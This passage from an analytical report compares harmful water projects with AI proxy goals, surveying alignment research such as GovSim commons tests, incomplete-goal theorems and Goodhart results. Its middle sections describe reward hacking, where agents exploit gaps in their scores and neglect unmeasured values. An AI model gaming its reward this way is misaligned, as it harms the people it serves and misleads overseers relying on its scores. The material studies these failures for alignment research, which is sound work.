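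Two other papers change the GovSim setup. *Theory of Scene* (2026) stops the agents from talking and leaves out the line about what would happen if everyone did the same, because that line would give them the reasoning the test is supposed to reveal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything that is left. In the original GovSim, all agents have equal rights, which is seldom true of people who share a real pasture or well.

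No published study seems to have tested a language model on Tanaland, the Moros or a close equivalent. Such a test should be feasible, since a newer version of the Moro game lets participants play directly on a computer. It would also be harder than GovSim, because the agent would have to decide what "better living conditions" means, ask for information it hadn't been given, and wait years for some of the effects. In GovSim the agent can see the numbers, and overfishing shows up within a month.

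### The programmer decides what can go wrong

A simulation can test whether a planner copes with the side effects that the simulation's designers included. It can also help separate the two kinds of error, because researchers can change an agent's goal in the same world, as with GovSim's greedy newcomer, or keep the goal and add information, as with the line about everyone doing the same.

But the results don't show whether the author's assumptions about the world are right. In the Moro program, severe overgrazing destroys the pasture permanently. That was a common view of the Sahel when Dörner's group described the game in the 1980s, but later evidence from the Ferlo suggests that pasture can recover once fenced off from livestock. A player who lets the herd grow too large might therefore do better in reality than in the game, or at least have a second chance. GovSim's pasture has the opposite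 fault. Its grass doubles every month regardless of rain, and it has no wells, so a borehole cannot cause a disaster there.

The most serious gap in a simulation is a danger its programmers have never heard of. If UNICEF had commissioned a simulation of rural Bangladesh in 1970, the programmers would have included ponds, cholera and the price of pumps, but they would have had no reason to include arsenic in the groundwater. A person or an AI agent could have played it a thousand times, learned to drill as many shallow wells as possible and received an excellent score. A simulation of the Senegal River ten years later could have been more useful. Bilharzia had already spread through Sudan's irrigation canals, so a programmer who had read about them could have included the snails that carry the disease.

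## What the planners lacked: knowledge, measures or warning signs

The tubewells in Bangladesh and the Diama Dam both made people ill, but advice that would have saved one project would not have helped the other.

The table compares the five main projects. It leaves out the PlayPump, which failed to meet its own goals.

| | Tubewells in Bangladesh | Taps in Arsi | Deep wells in the Sahel | Diama Dam | Global water target |
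|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Drinking water free of germs | Less time and strain carrying water | Water for cattle all year | Keep out salt and irrigate the valley | Halve the share of people without safe water |
| Met? | Yes, by coverage | Yes | Yes | Salt yes, irrigation only partly | Only by type of source |
| Harm | Skin lesions, cancers, heart disease | More births on scarce land, smaller children | Cattle starved in drought | Schistosomiasis | Contaminated sources counted as safe |
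| What was missing | A test for arsenic | The effect of lighter work on births | The amount of grass in a dry year | The snails' response to fresh, still water | Tests for germs |
| Who already knew | Nobody in 1970, doctors in Calcutta from 1983 | Nobody for certain, though some biologists expected it | Herders and some agronomists | Some health consultants | The officials who ran the indicator |
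| Latency | About 10 years for skin lesions, over 20 for cancer | At most seven years | Until the next drought | 18 months | None, since the water was already dirty |
| Who bore the harm | Families who drank the water | Young children, perhaps mothers | Herders, especially those who lost reserve pasture | Villagers and sugar workers | People whose dirty water counted as safe |
| Reversible? | Wells yes, cancers no | Births may fall again, lost growth is harder to regain | Pasture mostly, herds slowly | Drugs cure it, but people catch it again | Yes, by changing the measure |
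| Evidence | Strong for arsenic, disputed for the net effect | Moderate for births, weak for children's size | Good that cattle starved, poor on the wells' share | Strong for the outbreak, fair for the dam's share | Strong for contamination, weak for misdirected spending |

A harm can be easy to stop in theory and still last for decades. The groundwater expert Peter Ravenscroft told the magazine Undark that even a small increase in well-placed deep tubewells could virtually end arsenic poisoning in Bangladesh within five to ten years. Yet *Report Charges ‘Nepotism and Neglect’ on Bangladesh Arsenic Poisoning* (Funkhouser, 2016) states that tens of millions of people were still drinking water contaminated with arsenic two decades after the problem was discovered. In the report the title refers to, Human Rights Watch accused the government of letting political favouritism distort its efforts.

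### Sorting the failures

The planners in Bangladesh missed a property of the water that nobody had measured. Those in Arsi did not anticipate that people would respond by having more children. Officials in the Sahel removed one limit on the herds without asking what the next limit would be. The OMVS overlooked an interaction between species, in which fresh water helped a snail that carried a worm. The proxy used for the global target recorded how a water source was built but not what the water contained.

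These categories overlap. The taps in Arsi also removed a limit, since heavy work had probably been holding down births, and the Diama Dam removed the salt that had held down the snails. One could reasonably put all three under "removed limits". The same thing happens outside farming. Pérez-Ortiz cites estimates that self-driving cars have about 21% lower operating emissions, but that easier travel could lead households to drive 2% to 47% further. Over their whole life, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than electric cars with drivers.

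The narrower sorting is more useful to a planner because it groups the failures by the fact that would have changed each plan, and therefore by whom to ask. A chemist who knew nothing about Bangladeshi villages could have found the arsenic, but could have analysed Arsi's tap water perfectly and found nothing wrong. Planners in the Sahel needed someone who knew the pastures, and those on the Senegal River needed someone who knew about parasites. For the global target, the officials already had the relevant fact.

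Sorting the failures this way makes each seem to have a single cause, but missing latrines and infected migrant workers also helped the worm spread at Richard-Toll, and the herders near the Christine borehole lost grass partly because they had no power to keep strangers out.

Pérez-Ortiz separates problems in which people lack knowledge from problems in which they disagree about the aim. When people lack knowledge, the paper recommends foresight and plans that would work under several possible conditions. When they disagree, it recommends mapping the whole system and showing how much a gain on one aim would set back another. In Bangladesh in 1970, the problem was a lack of knowledge, as nobody disputed that children should not die of cholera. At Christine in 1973, Barral knew that more pumping would be disastrous for the pasture, but herders fleeing from Mali needed water at once. Both problems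 were present in Arsi, where nobody had measured the effect of taps on births and people could disagree about whether more babies were a harm.

### Would a better goal have been enough?

A better goal can change what planners choose, given what they already believe. It can also make them look for things they would otherwise have ignored. If a goal helps only by making them look, it depends on somebody having the answer.

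"Improve health" was already the right goal in Bangladesh, but it would not have helped in the early 1970s. A planner who cared only about the villagers' health would have drilled the same wells and had nobody to ask about arsenic. By the late 1980s, the same planner could have asked the doctors in Calcutta. The coverage target discouraged such questions because a poisoned well counted as much toward it as a clean one.

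In Arsi, the goal of saving women's labour left out children's nutrition and the shortage of land. But if the planners had aimed for healthy, well-fed families, they would probably still have built the taps, and rightly, because fewer infants died in the villages that got them. The broader goal would have changed little unless they had expected more births, in which case it could have led them to offer contraceptives as well.

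Officials in the Sahel who aimed to keep cattle alive through a drought would still have drilled the boreholes if they believed that water was the main shortage. But that goal would have given them an obvious reason to ask how many cattle the district could feed in a dry year, and herders and agronomists had useful answers. The better goal would probably have prevented much of the harm here, provided that officials asked them.

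The Diama Dam is the strongest example of a project that a better goal could have helped, because the OMVS already had warnings about bilharzia. If the OMVS had judged its success partly by the number of people infected, even an official who thought an outbreak unlikely would have had a reason to pay for latrines and weed clearing.

The global target's stated aim of safe drinking water was sound, but its measure was flawed. Testing the water would have prevented the mistaken announcement of 2012, but would not have made any water safer.

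### What specialists knew

Robert Merton's 1936 essay was about *unanticipated* consequences, so it doesn't cover the global target, which officials knew would count contaminated wells as safe. Merton's main example of error was assuming that an action that worked before will work again. He also pointed out that learning more takes time and effort, so acting without full knowledge can be reasonable.

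In his terms, Bangladesh's planners were at first in ignorance and later in error. The first official report of arsenic poisoning in West Bengal, in December 1983, covered only 63 people in three villages, according to *Arsenic calamity in the Indian subcontinent* (2002). But the same delta extends into Bangladesh. *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years* reports that nobody anticipated the problem there until 1993, when WHO raised the possibility of contamination in the areas next to West Bengal.

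*How the West poisoned Bangladesh* describes critics' argument that the aid agencies should have known more about the local geology. The agencies' defence that they followed the standards of the time is convincing for the 1970s, but weakens with every year after 1983.

At Diama, the officials who made the decision had received two alarming reports and several reassuring ones. Merton's "imperious immediacy of interests" fits them fairly well, since drought had just ruined the region. But they also had to decide which reports to believe, and most of them could not have judged the parasitology for themselves.

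### What residents knew

The best-known argument for listening to residents is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott. Scott argues that governments simplify places so that officials can understand and control them from a distance. In doing so, they lose *metis*, his word for the practical knowledge that people gain from living and working somewhere. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes his description of the conditions behind the worst planning disasters: a society that officials have made easy to read, faith in large-scale scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a population too weak to resist.

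The Sahel fits this account best. Herders knew how long the grass would last and who would come if a pump was running, but they petitioned to have the pumps turned off only after the government had drilled the wells.

Scott also helps explain the global target. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he contrasts local names for people and places, which are precise enough for residents, with official names designed for outsiders who work in many places. The category "improved source" is likewise designed for outsiders. It lets an official compare Ethiopia with Jordan, but it leaves out what residents of either country already know, such as which nearby pumps run dry.

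His theory doesn't explain Bangladesh. Families there bought most of the tubewells with their own money, and no authoritarian government forced the wells on their villages. Local knowledge could not have revealed the arsenic either, because nobody can taste it and it takes a decade to produce a visible symptom. In Arsi, women knew better than anyone how exhausting the walk for water was, but someone had to compare hundreds of women across several villages to see that taps raised the birth rate.

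Residents may also disagree with each other, as the herders near Christine did about the borehole. Officials would have learned about the conflict by listening to them, but that would not have settled it.

In *The Aestheticising Vice*, his 1999 review of Scott's book, the economist Paul Seabright complained that people enjoy stories in which experts fail. He described a wealthy couple with no winemaking experience who planted a vineyard in the Languedoc on the advice of two professors. Critics soon compared its wine with the best of Bordeaux, though nobody he told the story to had expected the vineyard to succeed. Expert knowledge also worked in Bangladesh, where textbook chemistry finally showed which wells were dangerous.

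### Surprises that rescue a project

The economist Albert Hirschman thought planners' ignorance could be useful. The main example in *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) is a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in what is now Bangladesh. The mill opened in 1953 and made most of its paper from local bamboo, a plant that flowers once every 50 to 70 years and then dies. When the bamboo flowered, the managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages by boat, and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman argued that the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble. He called this the Hiding Hand, because it hides difficulties from people who underestimate their own ability to solve them.

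Hirschman even mentioned tubewells, as an unplanned remedy for irrigation schemes whose rivers turned out to have too little water.

Hirschman thought that difficulties should not appear too early, since people work hardest to save a project once they have committed money and reputation to it. This makes sense for a paper mill, which cannot run without bamboo. But a tubewell still pumps when the water contains arsenic, and the Diama Dam still kept out the sea when people nearby were infected with parasitic worms. The projects' accounts did not include the harm to these people, so nobody was forced to find a solution, and every year of delay exposed more of them.

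Hirschman's essay is more helpful on why planners miss local dangers. He describes "pseudo-imitation", in which promoters present a new project as a copy of one that worked elsewhere. For years they sold almost any river scheme as another Tennessee Valley Authority, the American programme of dams from the 1930s. Tubewells and boreholes are easy to treat as copies because the equipment is the same everywhere, even though the sediment, pasture and people differ from place to place.

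Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on large infrastructure projects. In the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits, costs were on average 53% above the estimate and benefits 11% below it. Hirschman had expected the extra benefits to outweigh the extra costs, but they did so in only 22% of the projects.

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that this test left out a project's unintended effects and its benefits over its whole life, and found that Hirschman's pattern prevailed among 161 projects financed by the World Bank. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, conceded that the pattern sometimes occurs, but said it was not typical and noted that the paper mill itself had ended in disaster.

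Flyvbjerg and Sunstein measured a project's benefits by comparing its first-year use with the forecast. They give evidence that a poor first year usually predicts poor later years, which is a fair defence of using this measure for railways. By the same measure, Bangladesh's tubewells would have been an outstanding success. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's results show that planners are usually too optimistic about cost and demand, but a measure based on use cannot reveal how often popular projects do harm.

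### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also accuse Hirschman of sampling on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome and then drawing conclusions about what causes it. Someone who studies only successful entrepreneurs may find that nearly all were optimists and conclude that optimism leads to success, without noticing the optimists who went bankrupt. Hirschman chose mostly projects that ended well. The same objection applies to the water projects in this report, which attracted attention because they went wrong.

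Somebody had warned of trouble in the Sahel and at Diama before it came. But if somebody predicts trouble for nine out of ten projects, including the successful ones, finding a warning before a failure tells us little. Planners on the Senegal River had worried most about malaria, which did not cause an epidemic comparable to the one that occurred. The correct warning stands out in hindsight, but at the time it was one of several. These cases can show how a project causes harm while meeting its goal, but not how often this happens.

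The best evidence on the usual effect of cleaner water comes from randomised trials. For *Water Treatment And Child Mortality* (2023), Kremer, Luby and colleagues found 52 trials of water treatment in poorer countries and obtained data on child deaths from 18 of them. On average, treatment reduced the odds of death before age five by about a quarter (odds ratio 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.93). They expect a new programme to achieve a reduction of 23%. Where 50 in 1,000 children would otherwise die, that would save about 11 of them. The estimated cost is $28 to $72 for each year of healthy life gained, which makes water treatment one of the most cost-effective health programmes available.

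Most of the trials had measured diarrhoea rather than deaths, because deaths are too rare for a single trial to detect a difference reliably. Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024), who evaluated the review, credit it with estimating deaths directly, where others had assumed that deaths rise and fall with reported illness. Pooling trials matters because a single trial's estimate can be imprecise. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021) found that four years of free chlorine in Kenya cut child deaths by 63%, or 1.4 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 2.5 points.

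The pooled figure warrants some caution. In an earlier version with 15 trials, Kremer and colleagues reported that 25 research teams had no usable records of deaths and nine never replied. They found no sign that the missing data had biased the result, though such checks are weak with so few trials. The predicted odds ratio for a single new programme ranged from 0.29 to 1.50, so the data did not exclude a rise in deaths. Chlorine is unlikely to kill children, and the range is probably wide because the trials recorded so few deaths.

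Of the 15 trials behind the average, 12 also tested the same treatment, chlorine, while two tested filters and one tested spring protection. None involved damming a river or drilling for groundwater. Adding chlorine to water that people already drink changes little else in their lives, so less can go wrong. A trial that counts deaths among small children would also miss a cancer that appears 20 years later. The trials therefore strongly support treating water, but they are weaker evidence that a new dam or borehole will be harmless.

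### Did some of the projects do more good than harm?

A project can poison people and still leave the population better off than it would have been. To judge whether it did, one has to estimate what would have happened without the project and measure the gains and losses in a common unit, such as years of life.

A rough calculation shows how deadly arsenic would have to be for Bangladesh's wells to have done net harm. In Barisal, deaths before age five rose by about 52 per 1,000 children, with a lower bound of 14, when families gave up their contaminated wells. Suppose that getting the wells had originally saved 14 children per 1,000 births and that each gained 60 years of life, for a total of 840 years. If an arsenic death shortens a life by 20 years, the wells did net harm only if arsenic eventually kills more than 42 of the 1,000. Atkins and colleagues put the share of polluted wells at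 one in four. If a quarter of people drank from them, arsenic would have to kill about one in six of those drinkers.

To offset the 14 children saved by the tubewells, arsenic would have to kill a larger share of the people who drank it than the one in ten whom Smith and colleagues expected to die of cancer at ten times Bangladesh's limit. If the tubewells saved 52 children, it would have to kill more than half. Arsenic also causes fatal heart disease, but on these figures the tubewells probably did net good.

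The number of children saved is the weakest assumption, because early studies in Matlab were disappointing and the ponds may have become dirtier by 2000. If the wells saved hardly any children, their main benefit was convenience, and the poisoning outweighs that.

The estimate of arsenic deaths matters just as much. Food Safety News' *Millions Chronically Exposed to Arsenic in Water* (2010) reported that arsenic caused one in five deaths across Bangladesh, but that share comes from the Araihazar study and cannot be right for districts where only a few wells are contaminated. If it did hold across the country, the wells would be a net harm even with 52 children saved.

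Comparing the wells only with ponds is also too generous to the planners, because they had other options once arsenic was a known risk. *Access to Drinking-water and Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* cites estimates that 27% of shallow tubewells exceed the national arsenic limit, but only 1% of deep ones do. A village with one tested deep well near its houses could have had most of the benefit with very little of the arsenic. So the programme may have saved more lives than it took and still have been badly run from the late 1980s.

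The taps in Arsi are easier to judge. Fewer small children died, and even if some of the survivors ate less as a result, few parents would give up the taps. Nobody has reliable enough figures to make the same comparison for the Sahel's wells.

At Diama, a single total of gains and losses might hide the most important fact, that some farmers gained a dry-season crop while other people along the river got worms and no irrigated land. A large enough harvest could make the total positive even if none of the infected people were cured.

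## The mathematics of an incomplete goal

Bangladesh's coverage target counted wells whether or not anyone had tested them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses goals with this kind of gap. In its model, people value many things, the goal includes only some of them, and resources are limited. The paper is about AI agents, but its argument also applies to an agency with a drilling budget.

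### The model and its theorems

Suppose people care about *L* attributes of the world, such as the number of pumps, the purity of the water and the condition of the pasture. A state of the world is a list *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L) of the level of each attribute. Its true value is U(*s*), which increases whenever any attribute increases. Only states with C(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so once resources are fully used, at C(*s*) = 0, people can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a floor *b*ᵢ, the lowest level it can reach.

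The agent maximises a proxy for U that depends on fewer than *L* of the attributes. It changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. Another use for the resources is enough to make the agent lower the missing attribute, even if lowering it does not in itself raise the score.

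Ending at the floor may not matter. A goal that ignores the colour of the pumps will produce unpainted pumps, and nobody will mind. A second theorem therefore sets out when the loss can be as large as you like. It has two conditions:

- For every level of value *u*, the set of states with C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
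- The floor of at least one missing attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. Diminishing returns are one common reason the first condition holds.

### Pumps and testing

Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 to divide between pumps (*m*) and water testing (*t*). The true value to the villagers is √*m* + √*t*, so each extra unit spent on either adds less than the one before. The agency's goal includes only pumps.

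| Spent on pumps | Spent on testing | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 65 | 35 | 14.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The agency starts with too few pumps, so pursuing its incomplete goal increases the true value at first. At (20, 80), spending another unit on pumps adds about 0.11 to the true value, while taking that unit from testing subtracts only 0.06. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the proxy measures whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resources, and the agent wastes nothing, small improvements in the proxy also improve true value.

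At (50, 50) the two are equal, and every later transfer does net harm. An evaluator who visited at that point would find the best possible result and might recommend more of the same. The pump count would keep rising to 100. Nearly half of the later loss comes from the last five units, when the agency gives up the little testing it still does.

Reward hacking is the term for an agent exploiting gaps in its score, but not everyone would apply it to all of this decline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves it for cases where the true result falls below that of an ordinary baseline policy. If the baseline is the original split, hacking begins only when pumps take more than 80. Between 50 and 80, the villagers are still better off than they were at the start, though worse off than they could be.

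Few agencies care only about their targets. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards tasks that their employer can measure. They let λ be the weight that an agent gives to its score, and 1 − λ the weight that it gives to what people really want. In the pump example, the agency then maximises √*m* + (1 − λ)√*t*, which gives

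*t*/*m* = (1 − λ)².

When the agency gives equal weight to its target and the villagers (λ = 0.5), it spends 80 on pumps and 20 on testing, which is much less testing than it should do. When λ is 0.9, it spends 99 on pumps and 1 on testing. Caring somewhat about the missing attribute keeps testing above its minimum in both cases.

The formula for value is only an illustration. In it, testing has value even with no pumps, and the loss is limited because the pumps are worth 10 even with no testing. If the value were log *m* + log *t*, no number of pumps could make up for having no testing, and the loss would grow without limit as *t* approached zero.

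### Which projects traded something away

The theorem fits projects whose goal omitted something that competed with what it measured. PlayPumps International advertised the number of pumps, but money spent installing them could not be spent on consulting villagers or arranging repairs. The global water target likewise gave as much credit for cheap covered wells as for treated water, though it may not have changed spending much.

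That target also treated a means as an end, since a well's construction matters only because it helps keep the water clean. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that learning a reward from human choices can cause this confusion, because people choose some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. In the paper's simple example, even slight confusion between the two leads the agent to the worst possible result.

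The Sahel case fits the theorem if we take the number of cattle as the goal. Cattle turn grass into more cattle, so an agent maximising the herd would use up the pasture. At Diama, people's worm infections freed no resources for irrigation, but latrines and weed clearing would have cost money that could go to canals. The theorem therefore explains the missing precautions but not the outbreak. It explains little in Arsi, because nobody there took food from children to build taps.

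Another result from Wang and Huang applies better to Diama. They assume that evaluators must check each tool an agent can use and each pair of tools that might interact. Ten tools have 45 pairs, while a hundred have 4,950. If every pair matters and evaluators add five checks per tool, they cover 91% of what needs checking with ten tools but only 10% with a hundred. In practice most pairs may hardly matter, so the second figure is probably too low. But an inspector on the Senegal River could have approved the dam, the canals and the hiring of migrant workers separately without noticing their combined effect.

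### Arsenic and the value of a test

The planners of the 1970s made a model error that led to the first arsenic poisonings in Bangladesh, and a more complete goal would not have corrected it. The theorem does not explain these poisonings, because the planners did not give up clean water to get more pumps.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) likewise separates deciding what goals an AI system should have from knowing what its actions will do. In one example, a system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. This seems harmless, but an undiscovered pathogen relies on nearly the same binding, a danger that even a perfectly stated goal would not reveal.

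A planner who suspects a danger can estimate whether it is worth paying to find out. Testing a sample of wells pays if

*p* × *d* × (*H* − *R*) > *S*,

where *p* is the chance that the poisoning is widespread, *d* is the chance that the sample would then reveal it, *H* is the value of the harm that a response would prevent, *R* is the cost of that response, and *S* is the cost of the sample.

The inputs below describe a programme of 10,000 shallow wells. Many of these inputs are assumptions, and the prices come from different years, so the result is only a rough guide.

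| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People drinking from each well | 20 | Assumption |
| Wells contaminated, if poisoning is widespread | 25% | Atkins and colleagues, for Bangladesh |
| Deaths among people who drink from them | 1 in 20 | Assumption, half of Smith and colleagues' cancer estimate for very high concentrations |
| Years of life lost per death | 20 | Assumption |
| Value of a year of life | $50 | Middle of Kremer and colleagues' cost range for gaining a healthy year by treating water |
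| Laboratory tests of 100 wells | $5,000 | Assumption of $50 each |
| Field tests of all 10,000 wells, if the sample finds arsenic | $50,000 | Assumption of $5 each |
| A deep well for every 100 people affected | $400,000 | Bangladeshi price of $800 each, with sharing assumed |

If the poisoning is widespread, 50,000 people drink contaminated water, 2,500 of them die of it, and they lose 50,000 years of life between them. That makes *H* $2.5 million and *R* $450,000. A random sample of 100 wells would almost certainly include a contaminated one, so *d* is close to 1. The test pays if

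*p* > 5,000 / (2,500,000 − 450,000) ≈ 0.0024,

or about one chance in 400.

Testing 20 wells would usually be enough to detect the contamination. The chance of finding at least one contaminated well among *n* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the contaminated share. If *q* is 25%, a sample of 20 wells would include a contaminated one 99.7% of the time. If *q* were only 4%, as in the British Geological Survey's samples from Nawabganj, a sample of 20 would include one 56% of the time and a sample of 100 would include one 98% of the time. These figures assume that the planner picks wells at random from the whole area.

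The threshold is sensitive to the number of deaths. If only one drinker in a hundred died, the threshold would rise from one in 400 to one in ten, because the deep wells would barely be worth their cost. The calculation also depends on families using the deep wells and not going back to the ponds.

Discounting could remove the case for testing. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, preventing deaths 20 years away is worth only about $300,000 today, less than the cost of the response. The planner would do nothing even after finding arsenic, so the test would not be worth paying for because its result could not change the decision.

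A planner in 1970 could reasonably have put the chance of widespread arsenic below one in 400, but that estimate was hard to defend once doctors in Calcutta were seeing patients with arsenic poisoning. By 1992 the British chemists already had well water in their laboratory, so testing it for arsenic would probably have added little cost.

However, the formula doesn't help with a danger that has never occurred to the planner, because *p* is then effectively zero. A planner could test for poisons in general. If separate tests for 30 possible poisons cost 30 times as much as one test, they would be worth the money only if the chance of finding a comparable disaster was above 7%. The real threshold would be lower, because the chemists measured 31 elements in the same samples.

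### Optimal, sustainable and safe

A planner with an accurate model and a complete goal can still choose a policy that ends in collapse. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen in a system with a tipping point. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* gives the standard definition of a tipping point, a critical threshold beyond which a tiny disturbance causes a large change.

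Barfuss and colleagues simplify this to an environment with two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, the agent can use the environment lightly for a low reward with no risk, or heavily for a high reward with a chance δ of collapse each year. The degraded state pays nothing. If the agent uses it lightly, it has a chance ρ of recovering each year. The value of a policy is a weighted average of its yearly rewards, with discount factor γ. They define their three terms as follows:

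- A policy is **optimal** if no other policy has a higher value from any state.
- It is **sustainable** if every state that the agent eventually visits has at least a minimum acceptable value.
- It is **safe** if every state that the agent eventually visits is inside a "safe operating space", which here means only the prosperous state.

Light use is always safe and heavy use never is. For heavy use starting from the prosperous state, the value is

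*r* × (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ),

where *r* is the high reward.

Suppose farmland yields 100 a year under heavy use and 50 under light use, and people need a value of at least 30. Barfuss and colleagues assume, based partly on studies of the Australian wheatbelt, that heavily farmed land takes about 100 years to collapse and 300 to recover. With γ at 0.97, heavy use is optimal because its value is 77, compared with 50 for light use. But this policy is neither sustainable nor safe, because it leads to collapse, after which the value is only 7, below the 30 people need. With the same figures, light use becomes optimal only if the planner discounts the future by less than about 0.7% a year.

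Of these results, this is the closest to the overgrazed Sahel, and it suggests that officials might have drilled the boreholes even if they had believed the herders' warnings. But the pasture probably recovers much faster than Australian farmland. If heavy grazing led to collapse after ten years on average and the grass took five to recover, the value would be 62 before a collapse and 53 after it. Heavy grazing would then count as sustainable, because the second figure includes income earned after the grass returns. A family whose cattle have starved may not be able to wait that long. Barfuss and colleagues make the same point about fishing communities, who would have to leave before the fish came back.

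They also drew all their parameters uniformly at random and found that policies that were optimal but neither sustainable nor safe were the third most common of eight combinations, so such policies don't require unusual parameter values. But real pastures and fisheries are not random draws, so this result doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

### When a proxy stays safe

A proxy can also fail because it contains errors, and an agent that looks for the highest scores will tend to select for those errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. Suppose officials score thousands of possible well sites and drill only at those with the highest scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare and a high score usually means a good site. If large errors are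 more common (a "thick tail"), the very highest scores may come mostly from errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are thick-tailed, selecting a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/*c*² − 1) can be counterproductive, where *c* is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of sites could therefore be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, officials would need a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors followed a bell curve, by the paper's approximation, a correlation of 0.99 would remain useful even for choosing the best site out of several billion.

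In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that a proxy can become less informative without becoming harmful. In the case they call benign, the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. Choosing higher scores then keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores shrinks towards zero. But in another example, the largest errors tend to occur where the true goal is lowest, and pushing the proxy up drives the goal down to its minimum. Bangladesh's green pumps had a milder version of this problem, since a family that looked for the least arsenic could end up with more germs.

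A rare exception can be enough to spoil a good measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible AI answers, which works just as well with wells:

| Type of well | Share of wells | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correctly ranks A above B, and C is so rare that the score looks reliable. Choosing wells at random gives an average quality of 0.74. Under the paper's formula for gradually favouring higher scores, average quality rises to about 0.86 as choices shift from B to A, then falls to 0.40 as they shift to C. Quality also rises and then falls in the pump example, but here no budget is involved.

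Testing a proxy's accuracy may not reveal that the proxy is catastrophic. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no state of a finite world is perfect, a proxy can be right about every state but one and still be catastrophic. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. The paper also responds to Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that ignore an attribute completely, by giving conditions under which a proxy that includes every attribute can be catastrophic too.

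These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They also concern an agent powerful enough to bring about whichever state it ranks highest. A drilling programme spreads its wells over thousands of sites, so one badly misjudged site poisons one village. The danger in Bangladesh was that the same mistake applied to about a quarter of the wells.

Limited optimisation of a crude proxy can still be useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that making a fixed goal safe for an extremely capable agent would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. But they also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: under a mild condition, even a proxy containing very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it gently enough. Installing the first pumps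 to replace a district's dirtiest ponds would be an example. The more pessimistic result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about most others, which seems too strong, since someone who does not want arsenic in one village will not want it in the next.

How gently an agent should optimise depends on how much its designers know. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied proxies trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

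√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far optimisation moves the agent from its original behaviour. Raising *K* much above log *M* brings no further gain and risks making things worse. More data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the limit on improvement by only about 41%.

The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A large AI model stood in for human judges, so Aouad and colleagues could see when the true score stopped improving, which designers who rely on real people usually can't do. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance where a proxy turns harmful, and the new formula only partly resolves that problem. Designers can use it to work out how the limit should grow with the data, but they would still need an independent measure of the true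 goal to find the limit.

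## What would have caught the harm, and what that means for AI agents

AI researchers have several ways to protect people when an agent's goal or its picture of the world may be wrong. The agent can ask people what they want, lose points for side effects, or keep several objectives separate. Its developers can test it on a small scale and watch what else changes. The people it affects can have the power to stop it. Water planners could have used a version of each method, so their projects are a rough test of which harms each would have caught.

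### Agents that ask

Designers used to write an agent's reward by hand and hope that it was complete. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Google DeepMind safety researcher Dragan (2024) recalls an early worry that a robot told to clean a room might sweep away a beautiful house of cards because nobody had thought to mention it.

Researchers therefore turned to agents that start out unsure of the goal and learn it from people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others formalized this idea in 2016, and their version is now often called an assistance game. The agent's reward is whatever the person really values. The person knows this better than the agent does, so the agent has a reason to watch and ask.

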